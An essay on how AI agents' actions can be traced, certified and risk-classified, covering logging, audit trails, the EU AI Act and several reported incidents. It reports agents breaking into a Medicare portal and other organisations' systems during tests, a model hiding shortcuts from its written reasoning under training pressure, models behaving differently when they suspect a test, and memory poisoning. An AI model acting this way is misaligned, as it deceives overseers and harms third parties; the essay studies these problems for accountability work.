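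Replays have practical problems too. The provider may have retired the model, and a model that detects that the replay is a test may behave differently.

Non-determinism also makes gaps in the record harder to fill. An engineer can recreate a step missing from a deterministic program's log by running the program again on the same input, but rerunning an agent may not reproduce the missing step. Agents therefore need better records than older software did, although what counts as tracing an outcome has not changed.

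### A log for one dinner

Answering all four questions would require a log of the dinner booking that records much more than the messages to the three restaurants.

| Question | What the log must hold |
|---|---|
| What happened? | The time, recipient and contents of each message, and each restaurant's reply |
| Which component caused it? | The model's full input at each step, including anything from memory; each tool call as the model wrote it and each message as the tool sent it; the versions of the model and the tool |
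| Why? | The user's request, the developer's instructions, the fields on each restaurant's form, and the design decisions and tests behind the booking tool |
| Who must answer? | The user and account the agent acted for, the permissions in force and who set them, who approved the tool's release, and the contracts between the companies |

A user who wants the first two restaurants to erase the data needs only the list of messages. To find out how the home address got into a message, an investigator would compare the model's tool call with the message sent. If the address is only in the message, the tool added it. An agent's log would not normally include design decisions, approvals or contracts, so someone has to keep those separately and link them to the booking.

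Longer tasks are harder to record completely. If a system fully records each step with probability *p*, and gaps occur independently, it records all *n* steps with probability *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. At *p* = 0.95, the record of a three-step chain is complete about 86% of the time, but that of a 20-step chain only about 36% of the time. For the 20-step record to be complete 95% of the time, *p* would have to be about 0.997. Jenkins and colleagues say that when one instruction sets off a long chain of actions, attribution becomes harder at each successive step. The growing chance of a gap in the record is one reason for this.

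Real gaps are probably not independent, because they cluster where a supplier keeps no log or won't share it. If logging failed for the whole of 5% of runs and recorded every step in the rest, 95% of chains would be complete, however long they were. A supplier that never kept a log would leave every chain that passed through it incomplete. Some gaps are also harmless, since an investigator who wants to know about the address doesn't need a record of the agent checking the weather.

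### Finding the agent or step at fault

Even with detailed logs, someone has to work out where a task went wrong. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, with each failure annotated to show the agent responsible and the decisive step. They then tested three automated methods of identifying both. The best results were 53.5% accuracy for the agent and 14.2% for the step, and some methods did worse than random guessing. Even the reasoning models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, were not accurate enough for practical use.

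Those figures date from May 2025, and today's models would probably do better. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) cites ten more works on the problem, including new benchmarks and a method that turns flat logs into causal graphs.

Missing records cannot explain most of these errors, because the annotators had identified the agent and the step for each failure, though they found the work laborious. This suggests that the weakness is in the automated tools. A smaller, conceptual difficulty is that some failures have no single decisive step. If one agent doesn't pass on that the diner has coeliac disease, and the next doesn't ask about dietary needs, either could have prevented the mistake. Courts and accident investigators have long dealt with failures that have several causes, so this doesn't require a new idea of traceability, but it does make a single accuracy figure harder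 to interpret.

### Identifiers, delegations and approvals

A restaurant may know which agent failed without knowing whose agent it was. Under the NIST principle reproduced by myctrl.tools, a log should identify that person or company. If the agent uses its owner's account, the log shows the owner's name but not whether the owner or the agent acted. Giving each agent its own identifier, linked to its user and provider, would show both whose agent it was and whether it acted.

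Signed delegation adds proof of what the user allowed. The user's device cryptographically signs a short statement, for example that this agent may book one table tonight and share a name and phone number. Others can check who issued the statement and whether anyone has altered it. If the agent passes the task to a second agent, the first agent signs a narrower statement and attaches the original. The restaurant's system can check the chain of statements before it accepts the booking, and an investigator can check it later.

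A signature proves that somebody with the user's key granted the authority, but not that the user wanted what the agent did with it. If text planted on a web page redirects an agent and the agent stays within its permissions, every signature in the chain will be valid. The agent is still a confused deputy, meaning a program tricked into misusing authority it was given, and the signatures show only whose authority it misused.

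Approvals inside a company can be even harder to trace. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a bank whose chatbot answers mortgage questions. Months after launch, a customer complains that the chatbot recommended an unsuitable product. The bank needs to know which version of the model was running, with what instructions and settings, who approved its release, and whether anyone had made an emergency change. In many organisations this information is scattered across configuration files, experiment trackers and email threads.

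Ojewale and colleagues propose a chronological, tamper-evident record of approvals, waivers and technical changes. Developers would give version numbers to instructions, search indexes, tool definitions and safety policies, so an investigator could see who changed them and when. The researchers have published software for this, which they say takes little effort to add. Since no single organisation controls a model from training to use, they also propose shared identifiers that would let companies connect their records.

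This design would suit a bank with regular suppliers. It would work less well for an agent that finds a translation service halfway through a task, because that service has probably not adopted the same identifiers. Tamper-evidence can reveal that someone changed an entry, but not that someone never made one.

### Whether written reasoning is a trace

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but this text may not accurately explain why an agent did something. The log of the dinner booking, for example, might contain the sentence "the restaurant may need an address to confirm". That sentence belongs in the log because the model produced it and it may have influenced the next step, but an investigator who treats it as the explanation for the disclosure could be mistaken.

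In October, Google published evidence on this point in Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) and the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During one training run, a penalty for shortcuts (ways to score well without doing the task properly) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the main results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in the first run.

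Anyone who relied on the model's written reasoning to find shortcuts would have missed about one in nine at the start of the run and more than one in three at the end. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the percentages may differ elsewhere. Still, written reasoning seems closer to testimony than to a trace. An investigator has a good lead if the text mentions a shortcut, but an omission is weak evidence that there was none, and weaker still if the developer has penalised what the model writes. An audit trail should therefore record how the developer treated the model's reasoning during training.

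Jenkins and colleagues suggest building agents that flag questionable actions and report their own contribution to failures. These reports would be open to the same doubt, especially if developers then trained agents to have fewer failures to report.

### The conflict with privacy

A log that let someone answer all four questions about the dinner would also be a detailed file on the diner, including a medical condition and anything else in the model's input. Jenkins and colleagues call this a paradox, because the records that make an agent accountable can amount to surveillance. Their example is a medical agent. People must be able to audit it because its errors could be catastrophic, but the audit trail may contain intimate details about patients. They think engineering alone can't resolve the conflict, because somebody has to judge how to balance accountability against privacy.

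Several techniques would reduce how much personal information tracing exposes. With layered access, a support worker might see only that a booking failed, while an investigator handling a complaint could open the messages. Selective disclosure would let a provider show that a message contained an address without revealing the address. Under retention rules, providers could delete routine records early and keep those a regulator might need. Jenkins and colleagues sensibly propose judging such measures by whether developers, regulators, affected users and courts can each answer the questions they are entitled to ask without seeing irrelevant personal information.

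The dinner log could easily pass this test if it only had to show what happened. It could record that an "address" went to the second restaurant without recording the address itself. Finding the cause is harder to reconcile with privacy. A planted instruction could be anywhere in the model's input, including a friend's private message, so an investigator may need all of it. The full input is therefore both the most useful part of the log and the most intrusive. A provider could encrypt it and let an independent body hold the key until someone complains, but the friend would still not know that a copy of the message existed.

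Deleting data to protect privacy can make a system harder to check. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) cites a police face recognition system that deleted images of people it didn't recognise, which hindered later attempts to assess whether the system was fair.

Their main warning is that record-keeping changes the activity it records. They build on Philip Agre's 1993 account of how companies reorganise work so that computers can track it, and argue that rules requiring records for accountability have a similar effect. They surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who manage, build or use algorithmic systems. Of these, 58 said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of the 58 thought the changes were positive. But 23 said employees had tried to resist or evade the records, and 47 said their organisation used records to monitor or improve staff performance.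 One respondent described people changing data in bulk to meet their targets and changing it back after the audit.

The survey relies on self-reports and covers algorithmic systems in general, so it doesn't show how common such evasion is with AI agents. Agent logs could be particularly revealing about staff, though, because they may include every request an employee types. Employees who expect a manager to read those requests may give the agent less context, or use a personal account that the employer doesn't log. Chappidi and colleagues suggest policies that restrict the use of such records for monitoring workers.

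Google's training run had a similar result, but in a different way. The penalty applied to the record, and the record looked better while the behaviour got worse. Anyone who wants reliable records should be careful about penalising what they contain.

### Logging under the EU's AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to build in automatic logging that lets regulators verify whether a system operated in line with its intended purpose, according to Ojewale and colleagues. As adopted in 2024, the Act also requires providers and the organisations that use these systems to keep the logs for at least six months.

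These duties do not apply yet, because the European Parliament adopted amendments in June 2026 that postponed them. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says that Brussels has only given itself more time. The table gives the dates from Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026).

| Duties | Date of application |
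|---|---|
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| Logging and other duties for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027, postponed by 16 months |
| Logging and other duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | August 2028 |

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, likewise says that the Act will take full effect in 2028. Even then, the logging duties would probably cover an agent that sorts job applications but not one that books restaurants, because booking a table is not a high-risk use.

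The GDPR already requires organisations to keep records of how they process personal data. But those records describe categories, such as "customer bookings", so an organisation can comply without recording what an agent did on a particular occasion.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and the government learned of it in September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released by a minister. The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models, and its task was to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public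 data.

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | At least 29 days |
| From the email to staff at the agency noticing it | Almost 36 hours |
| From the email to the prime minister's office learning of the breach | 9 days |

OpenAI traced what had happened. It said in its email that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. It reported no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records or other personal information. But the company took almost two months to notice the breach, which it found in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The records existed throughout, so the first delay was a failure of detection. A company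 that deleted its logs after 30 days might have had nothing left to find in August.

OpenAI handled disclosure poorly over the following month. It said it had planned to finish investigating before sending the agencies a full report, and conceded that it should have shared its early findings sooner (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email*, 2026). When it did write, it used a public inbox that the agency checked once a day. The prime minister said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026).

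Better tracing would probably not have shortened that month much, since OpenAI already knew about the breach. Chappidi and colleagues use a model by the public administration scholar Mark Bovens, in which accountability is a relationship between an actor and the forum to which it owes an account. OpenAI had much of the account by mid-August, but Services Australia, the forum, had not received it.

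Services Australia was much less able to trace the intrusion. It seems to have learned of it only from the email, and it relied on OpenAI's records for the assurance about patients' data, although OpenAI offered to provide supporting evidence. An agent identifier would not have helped, because an agent that gets in through a software flaw never has to present one. A legal deadline for telling the victim might have helped more. The GDPR gives organisations 72 hours to report a breach to a regulator, but only if the breach involves personal data. By OpenAI's account, the agent reached no personal data, so the rule would not have required a report even if the portal had been in Europe.

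## Certification of systems whose behaviour changes

A certifier tries to establish that an agent is fit for use before anything goes wrong, whereas an investigator traces its actions afterwards. The certifier tests a product against a set of requirements and states that it meets them, so that people who can't test it themselves can rely on it. EU law calls this checking conformity assessment and lets the makers of many products do it themselves.

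A certifier predicts that a system tested in one configuration will behave acceptably at another time and place. This is reasonable if the system's behaviour is repeatable and its boundary is fixed, so that people use the system the certifier tested. Jenkins and colleagues argue that one-time certification is insufficient for agents because they violate these assumptions. They point to random variation between runs, later changes to the system, and models that behave differently when they recognise a test. Running the same test more often can address only the random variation.

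### What 300 clean runs show

Suppose a tester gives the booking agent 300 dinner requests, drawn at random from the kinds it will receive in use, and the agent never sends anyone's home address. If the agent's true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of 300 runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>. For a failure rate of 1%, this is 4.9%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, *n* runs without a failure give an upper limit of about 3/*n* on the failure rate, at the same confidence.

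| Runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Random variation therefore doesn't prevent certification, but the certifier has to vouch for a low failure rate rather than perfect behaviour. Whether 1% is low enough depends on how many people use the agent. A provider that handles a million bookings a month could disclose almost 10,000 home addresses in that time without contradicting the test result.

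A test of only a few runs can easily miss a common failure. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. At that rate, a test of ten runs would have about a one in ten chance of containing no such failure.

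The upper limit applies only to conditions like those of the test. Suppose that one restaurant in twenty starts using a booking form with an address field, and that the agent fills in the field 40% of the time. Its overall failure rate is now 2%, twice the limit. The test provided no information about such forms because none of the 300 requests led to one. The limit also doesn't cover deliberate attacks, because attackers don't choose their inputs at random.

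### Changes after the test

An agent that passed a test in January may have changed by June. Its provider may have replaced the model, its memory may have accumulated notes about the user, and a booking service may have changed a tool the agent relies on. The provider knows when it replaces the model but may not know when another company changes a tool.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" of a high-risk system. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after its release, changes that the provider specified in advance do not count. A company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

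These rules suit deliberate changes to an agent better than changes that build up through use. Suppose a company uses an agent to sort job applications, one of the Act's high-risk uses. If the company connects it to a tool that searches applicants' social media, which the provider never planned for, the change could well be a substantial modification. But suppose the agent saves a recruiter's repeated corrections and after six months ranks older applicants lower. The provider planned for the memory but not for that result, and nobody made a decision that would prompt a new assessment. It is also unclear whether an agent "continues to learn" in the Act's sense if it saves notes while its underlying model stays the same.

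### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

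In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report by 凤凰网, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). This doesn't show that the model decided it was in a test or that it acted any differently. The model might also consider the possibility in most of its ordinary work, in which case we could learn little from the figure about how tests differ from real use.

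A certifier needs to know whether behaviour changes. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes awareness from "evaluation invariance", which means behaving consistently whether or not the model believes it is in a test. A model that always recognised tests but was invariant would be no harder to certify. In Anthropic's audits, 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored high for evaluation awareness, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. Anthropic defines a high score as meaning that awareness shaped "a substantive choice", so this figure comes closer than AISI's to measuring changed behaviour. But cheema objects that the wording is confusing and that Anthropic hardly estimates how much behaviour changed, or in which direction.

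*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that measured how two Claude models' behaviour changed when they were told they were being tested. Both models were given a task designed to tempt them into an illegitimate shortcut, and some runs began with an extra line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 7% of runs with this line, compared with 34% without it. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rates were 53% and 57%. The experiment used a single task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. The runs without the extra line were also tests, and Fable 5.2 may sometimes have recognised them as such, so 34% is not a measure of its everyday behaviour.

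Models can also behave worse when they suspect a test. AISI investigated its July incident by recreating the original test in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models. They therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

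A certifier can't correct for evaluation awareness by adding a fixed margin to the failure rate, because tests may overstate or understate that rate. More runs don't help, since even 30,000 clean runs would give a precise estimate only of how the model behaves in tests. Choosing another country's models doesn't avoid the problem either. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models' evaluation awareness rose within months from almost nothing to near the level of US models.

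### A test that was connected to the internet

Testers can also be wrong about which systems their test can reach. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests built by one outside partner. According to the test instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

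Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents in July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts (records of test runs). The AI agent it used for the search missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Anthropic found these in August while preparing material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. The company had gone about seven months without knowing that this test had reached a real organisation's system. It then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no further incidents as serious.

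TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026) reports that the first three incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, or about 0.004%. The models' failure rate should be calculated only from runs in which this kind of failure was possible, which means the run had a live connection and the model found a system it could break into. Most runs probably didn't meet both conditions, so the failure rate may be far higher than 0.004%.

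In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames a failure of operational security and two faults in the models' behaviour: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Better isolation would have protected the organisations but wouldn't have corrected either fault.

AISI's incident had a different cause. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests, tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October. The incident shows why it is hard to make a test both safe and realistic. Isolating a test makes it safer but less like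 real use, and a model may more easily recognise it as a test.

### Monitoring, re-testing and fixed rules

Jenkins and colleagues want continuous auditing, in which an agent is checked throughout its use and reassessed when its behaviour departs far enough from what the certifier saw. This can detect changes that nobody reported, such as the job-sorting agent's growing preference for younger applicants. It also avoids some of the difficulty with evaluation awareness, because it observes the agent doing real work. But it finds failures only after they happen, and it depends on good logs and monitoring, and AISI warns that monitoring is getting harder.

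Jenkins and colleagues acknowledge that techniques for auditing agents at scale are at an early stage. They also leave open who should watch for changes, who may suspend or revoke an approval, and what evidence would justify renewing it. Without answers, continuous auditing could produce many warnings that nobody has to act on. An AI auditor can also miss a failure it is looking for, as happened in Anthropic's first search.

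Re-testing after a substantial modification is cheaper, but it works only if someone notices the change, and any flaws in the original test remain when it is repeated. In peralice's experiment, the shortcut rate fell from 53% to 7% between the two versions of Fable when the test included the line about a benchmark, and from 57% to 34% when it didn't. The newer version was better in both cases, but a certifier who included the line would have greatly overestimated the improvement.

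A third approach is to put fixed rules around certain actions and leave the rest of the agent's behaviour flexible. Jenkins and colleagues call this a hybrid architecture, and it works much like a reference monitor. For example, an ordinary program could block any message to a restaurant that contains the user's home address. A certifier can test that program by conventional methods, and the result holds whether or not the model detects that it is being tested, and even after the provider replaces the model. But the certifier vouches only that this agent cannot send this address to a restaurant, and not for its judgement about anything the rules leave open.

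Fixed rules also have to work in the system as installed. Anthropic's tests relied on the fixed rule that the model had no internet access, but nothing enforced it because of the misconfiguration. For tasks that need little flexibility, Jenkins and colleagues suggest small, single-purpose models, whose permitted actions are easier to specify and test.

### How other fields certify what varies

Aviation regulators require any failure that would destroy an airliner to be extremely improbable, which they interpret as roughly one in a billion flight hours. Nobody can demonstrate this by sampling, because the 3/*n* rule would require three billion flight hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years on one aircraft. For flight software, certifiers therefore examine how the developers worked, including whether they can trace each piece of code back to a requirement. This method doesn't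 transfer well to agents, because nobody wrote a language model's behaviour line by line.

Pilots are a closer match, since their behaviour varies and they know when an examiner is watching. A pilot's licence covers only certain kinds of aircraft, and airline pilots have to pass regular checks to keep flying. Many airlines also analyse data from routine flights, which shows how crews fly when no examiner is present. But examiners can learn a lot from a few simulated emergencies because they have long experience of which skills tend to occur together in people, and they have no such experience with a new model. An agent may also run in a million copies that share the same flaw, whereas one pilot's bad habits affect only that pilot's flights.

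Regulators approve drugs whose effects vary from patient to patient. If none of the 3,000 people in a trial suffers a certain side effect, its true rate could still be almost one in a thousand, so regulators keep collecting reports after approval and can withdraw the drug. Unlike a drug, an agent may itself change after approval.

When the US Food and Drug Administration approves adaptive medical software, a 2022 law allows it to approve a plan for future changes at the same time. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them, and what risks they carry. It can then make those changes without a new application. The AI Act's exception for changes specified in advance is similar. Such a plan could cover an agent's scheduled model updates, but not a change that another company makes to a tool without warning.

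Regulators already limit certification to a stated scope, accept a small rate of failure, and withdraw approval when circumstances change, so random variation in an agent's behaviour and changes after certification look like practical problems. Jenkins and colleagues are right that one-time certification is insufficient for agents, but aviation and medicine don't rely on it either.

Evaluation awareness comes closer to being a problem with the concept of certification, because a certifier has to infer from a system's behaviour in a test how it will behave outside it. Regulators have faced this problem before. In 2015 US authorities revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The EU kept certifying cars and added tests on public roads.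 If a certifier could watch an agent's ordinary work without the model noticing, the existing concept of certification would work for agents too.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote the rule that recognised an emissions test, so investigators could find it in the software. A model may learn to distinguish tests from real use without anyone intending it, and there may be no identifiable rule to remove. The nearest equivalent of a road test is to study agents' ordinary work, which would mean reading users' private requests.

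## Whether new categories of risk are needed

"Evaluation awareness" is a recent term, but regulators had already met a similar problem in Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and reduced emissions during them. Many other new names for the risks of AI agents may likewise describe either a new problem or an old one in a new setting. Jenkins and colleagues leave open whether the existing vocabulary of security and privacy is enough.

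### A test for a new category

A category of risk is useful if it helps people find a problem and fix it. A proposed category therefore earns its name if at least one of these is true:

- The harm is not a case of an existing category.
- It calls for a different remedy.
- It changes who must act.

Almost any new technology changes remedies slightly, so the test should be read strictly. A remedy counts as different only if following the standard advice for the older category would leave the problem unsolved.

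SQL injection passed this test. Many websites find a user's record by sending a database a command written in SQL. In the 1990s programmers often built the command by pasting in whatever the visitor had typed. A visitor who typed a fragment of SQL instead of a name could change the command and make the database return everybody's records. The hacker magazine Phrack described the technique in 1998.

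SQL injection was a case of an older problem, because programmers already knew that they should check what users typed. But a firewall didn't stop the attack, because it arrived through the same form as ordinary requests. The reliable remedy was to send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never read the text as part of the command. Only the website's programmers could do this, not the firewall's administrators.

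The table applies the test to six candidates, most of them from Jenkins and colleagues.

| Candidate | Nearest older concept | New harm? | Different remedy? | Different people must act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive facts inferred from an agent's actions | Inference | No | No | No |
| Harm from a chain of lawful steps | Aggregation, secondary use | No | Partly | Yes |
| Corruption of an agent's memory | Data integrity | No | Mostly not | No |
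| Failures that cascade between agents | Systemic risk | No | No | Not if the older concept is systemic risk |
| Gradual influence on a user | Undue influence | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Vulnerability from reliance on an agent | Dependence on a trusted party | No | Partly | Partly |

### Inference and memory

An agent can learn sensitive facts that nobody told it. In one of Jenkins and colleagues' examples, an agent suggests going for a run and learns something about the user's physical state when the user declines. An agent that often has to read messages aloud may infer that its user has poor eyesight. A pet-care assistant's delivery schedule may show when a home is empty, which is useful to a scammer.

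Jenkins and colleagues object that existing classifications label kinds of data as sensitive or not, and so miss facts like these. The criticism is fair, but inference is a familiar category of risk. Military analysts in both world wars learned about enemy movements from the timing and volume of radio messages they couldn't read. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that publishing the name of an official's partner can count as processing sensitive data, because readers can infer the official's sexual orientation from it. Companies can use familiar remedies, such as collecting less data, hiding revealing patterns and limiting what they do with their inferences.

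Corrupted memory also resembles an older problem, the poisoning of training data. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide from a foundation known for its lists of software risks, describes an attacker who keeps telling an AI travel agent that chartered flights are free. The agent stores the false rule and later books flights without taking payment. OWASP says this goes beyond poisoning training data because the attacker changes a memory while the agent is using it.

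Memory poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts what an agent has stored, belongs to the existing category that security engineers call data integrity, as does a fraudster altering a price in an ordinary booking database. OWASP recommends checking content before the agent stores it, keeping sessions apart and taking snapshots so that an administrator can restore an earlier version. Database administrators already do all of this. A bad entry is harder to recognise in an agent's memory, since a sentence can be false in ways that no format check will detect, but that calls for better tools, not a new category. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) likewise describes memory poisoning as an existing failure that agents make worse.

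### Harm from a chain of lawful steps

*Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) makes the most developed case for a new category, which it calls compositional privacy harm. Privacy law attaches duties to each stage in the handling of personal data, such as collection, use, storage and disclosure. The paper argues that harm can arise from the way several mechanisms interact, even if nobody discloses a record.

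A model may memorise part of its training data, which someone may extract word for word. An attacker may also infer something from how the model responds. For example, anyone who learns that a person's record was among the hospital data used to train a model also learns that the person was a patient. Information may also move from the setting where a person shared it to one with different norms. KC and colleagues conclude that disclosure is only one of several points at which a risk becomes a harm.

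They define a compositional harm by three conditions:

1. Every step is lawful on its own.
2. Every step is necessary, so changing any one of them would have prevented the harm.
3. The chain as a whole breaks the norms of the original setting, or a law that protects the information, and has a real effect on the person.

They contrast compositional risk with cumulative risk. Two connected systems that both have weak security are an example of cumulative risk, and an inspector could find a fault in either one. In a compositional case, the inspector would look at each step and correctly find nothing wrong.

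In their main example, X has survived cancer and has a legal right not to tell insurers about it. X talks to a chatbot with its memory switched on about the fear that the cancer will return. Later, X asks the same chatbot for help with an insurance questionnaire. The chatbot's draft never mentions cancer but refers to regular hospital follow-ups and a "health-related" career break. X submits the answers, and the insurer's software, which has no access to the chatbot, rates X as a higher risk.

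KC and colleagues argue that existing rules miss this because each covers only one step or one system. The chatbot's operator assesses whether its memory store is secure. The insurer assesses its own software but doesn't ask how an applicant came to write an answer. The companies are not joint controllers, because they have no common purpose. If X contests the decision, the explanation traces it to words that X submitted.

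The weakest part of the example is the claim that every step is lawful. The operator's declared purpose is "personalised assistance", and KC and colleagues reply to critics that the GDPR does not tie a purpose to the setting in which someone shared the data. But regulators object to purposes that cover almost anything, and processing health data requires a further legal condition, such as explicit consent. If the operator had no valid basis for using a conversation about cancer to fill in an insurance form, one of the steps was unlawful. The harm would then fall outside the definition, and an inspector could find the fault without reconstructing the chain.

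The paper's appendix doesn't settle this, because it describes a different case. KC and colleagues present it as the full version of the example, but in the appendix the insurer's AI has direct or indirect access to the chatbot's model or memory, and that access is an obvious candidate for a breach.

Privacy scholars can also object that they described such harms long before AI agents. In 2006 the American legal scholar Daniel Solove listed 16 kinds of privacy problem, including aggregation, the combining of scattered facts about a person. In 2010 a US appeals court ruled that police had carried out a search when they tracked a suspect's car by GPS for four weeks, because the whole pattern of trips revealed far more than any single trip that a passer-by could have watched.

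KC and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They accept that data protection law already deals with a single company that combines data from several services, and say the hard cases are those in which no company ever has all the pieces. The GPS case is different, because the police did assemble the whole picture. But another item on Solove's list, secondary use, fits the insurance example better than aggregation does. Secondary use means using data for a purpose other than the original one without the person's consent, and in the example a single fact is passed on and nobody combines it with others.

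The harm itself is therefore not new. In KC and colleagues' everyday example, which involves no computer, a friend repeats at dinner what someone told them in confidence, and a guest passes it on to that person's employer. Contextual integrity already explains what is wrong in both cases.

The proposal is stronger on who must act, because it identifies a gap between companies that each inspect only their own step. KC and colleagues say responsibility should depend on each party's role in letting information cross from one context to another, but they do not name anyone to inspect the whole chain. Their second condition suggests a partial remedy, because any company in the chain can prevent it from being met. The chatbot's operator could do so most easily by storing each memory with the context in which the user shared it and keeping health conversations out of insurance forms. KC and colleagues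 make similar design recommendations.

### Cascades, influence and reliance

One agent's mistake can spread to other agents. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) gives the example of several agents that defend a company's network. One mistakes harmless traffic for a coordinated attack, and the others trust its alert and start shutting down or isolating parts of the network. Private disclosures also seem to spread from one agent to another.

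Economists use the term "systemic risk" for a similar danger in banking, where one bank's failure can bring down others that lent to it. Some remedies from finance would suit agents. In May 2010 automated trading contributed to a crash in which US share prices fell sharply and recovered within minutes. Exchanges then began to pause trading in any share whose price moved too far too quickly. A similar rule could require defence agents to get a person's approval before isolating more than a few machines.

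The concept of systemic risk also helps identify who must act. Central banks watch the whole financial system because no single bank can see all the connections, but nobody does this for agents that belong to different companies. Security researchers need systemic risk as a category, but they can borrow it from economics.

Gradual influence is harder to classify. Jenkins and colleagues define coercion as restricting someone's acceptable alternatives, persuasion as appealing openly to their judgement, and manipulation as covertly undermining it. Suppose an agent suggests restaurants several times a week and always lists its provider's partners first, with a label that says so. The user can easily refuse each suggestion, but after a year eats mostly at the partners' restaurants. Nobody coerced or deceived the user, or gave them an argument. Jenkins and colleagues warn that slight, persistent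 influence may be more dangerous than an overt attack, because people don't notice it adding up.

The nearest legal concept is undue influence. An English court can set aside a gift or contract if one party trusted the other to look after their interests and ordinary motives don't explain the transaction. The stronger party may have to show that the weaker one decided freely, for instance after taking independent advice. But this remedy applies to particular transactions, and none that result from a year of restaurant suggestions would be worth taking to court. To detect the influence, someone would have to compare what users choose with and without the suggestions, which only the provider, or a regulator with access to its data, could do.

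There is therefore a good case for treating gradual influence as a separate category, although advertising and social media raised the problem before agents did. There is much less evidence of how serious the problem is. Jenkins and colleagues give hypothetical cases, such as a prompt to stand up, which could protect the user's health or merely satisfy an insurer. They do not measure how much agents change people's choices over time.

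Reliance makes such influence easier. Someone whose agent has paid their bills, renewed their insurance and answered their letters for five years may no longer know which accounts they have. The provider could then double its fee with little risk of losing the customer, even if that person doesn't belong to any group that regulators usually regard as vulnerable, such as children.

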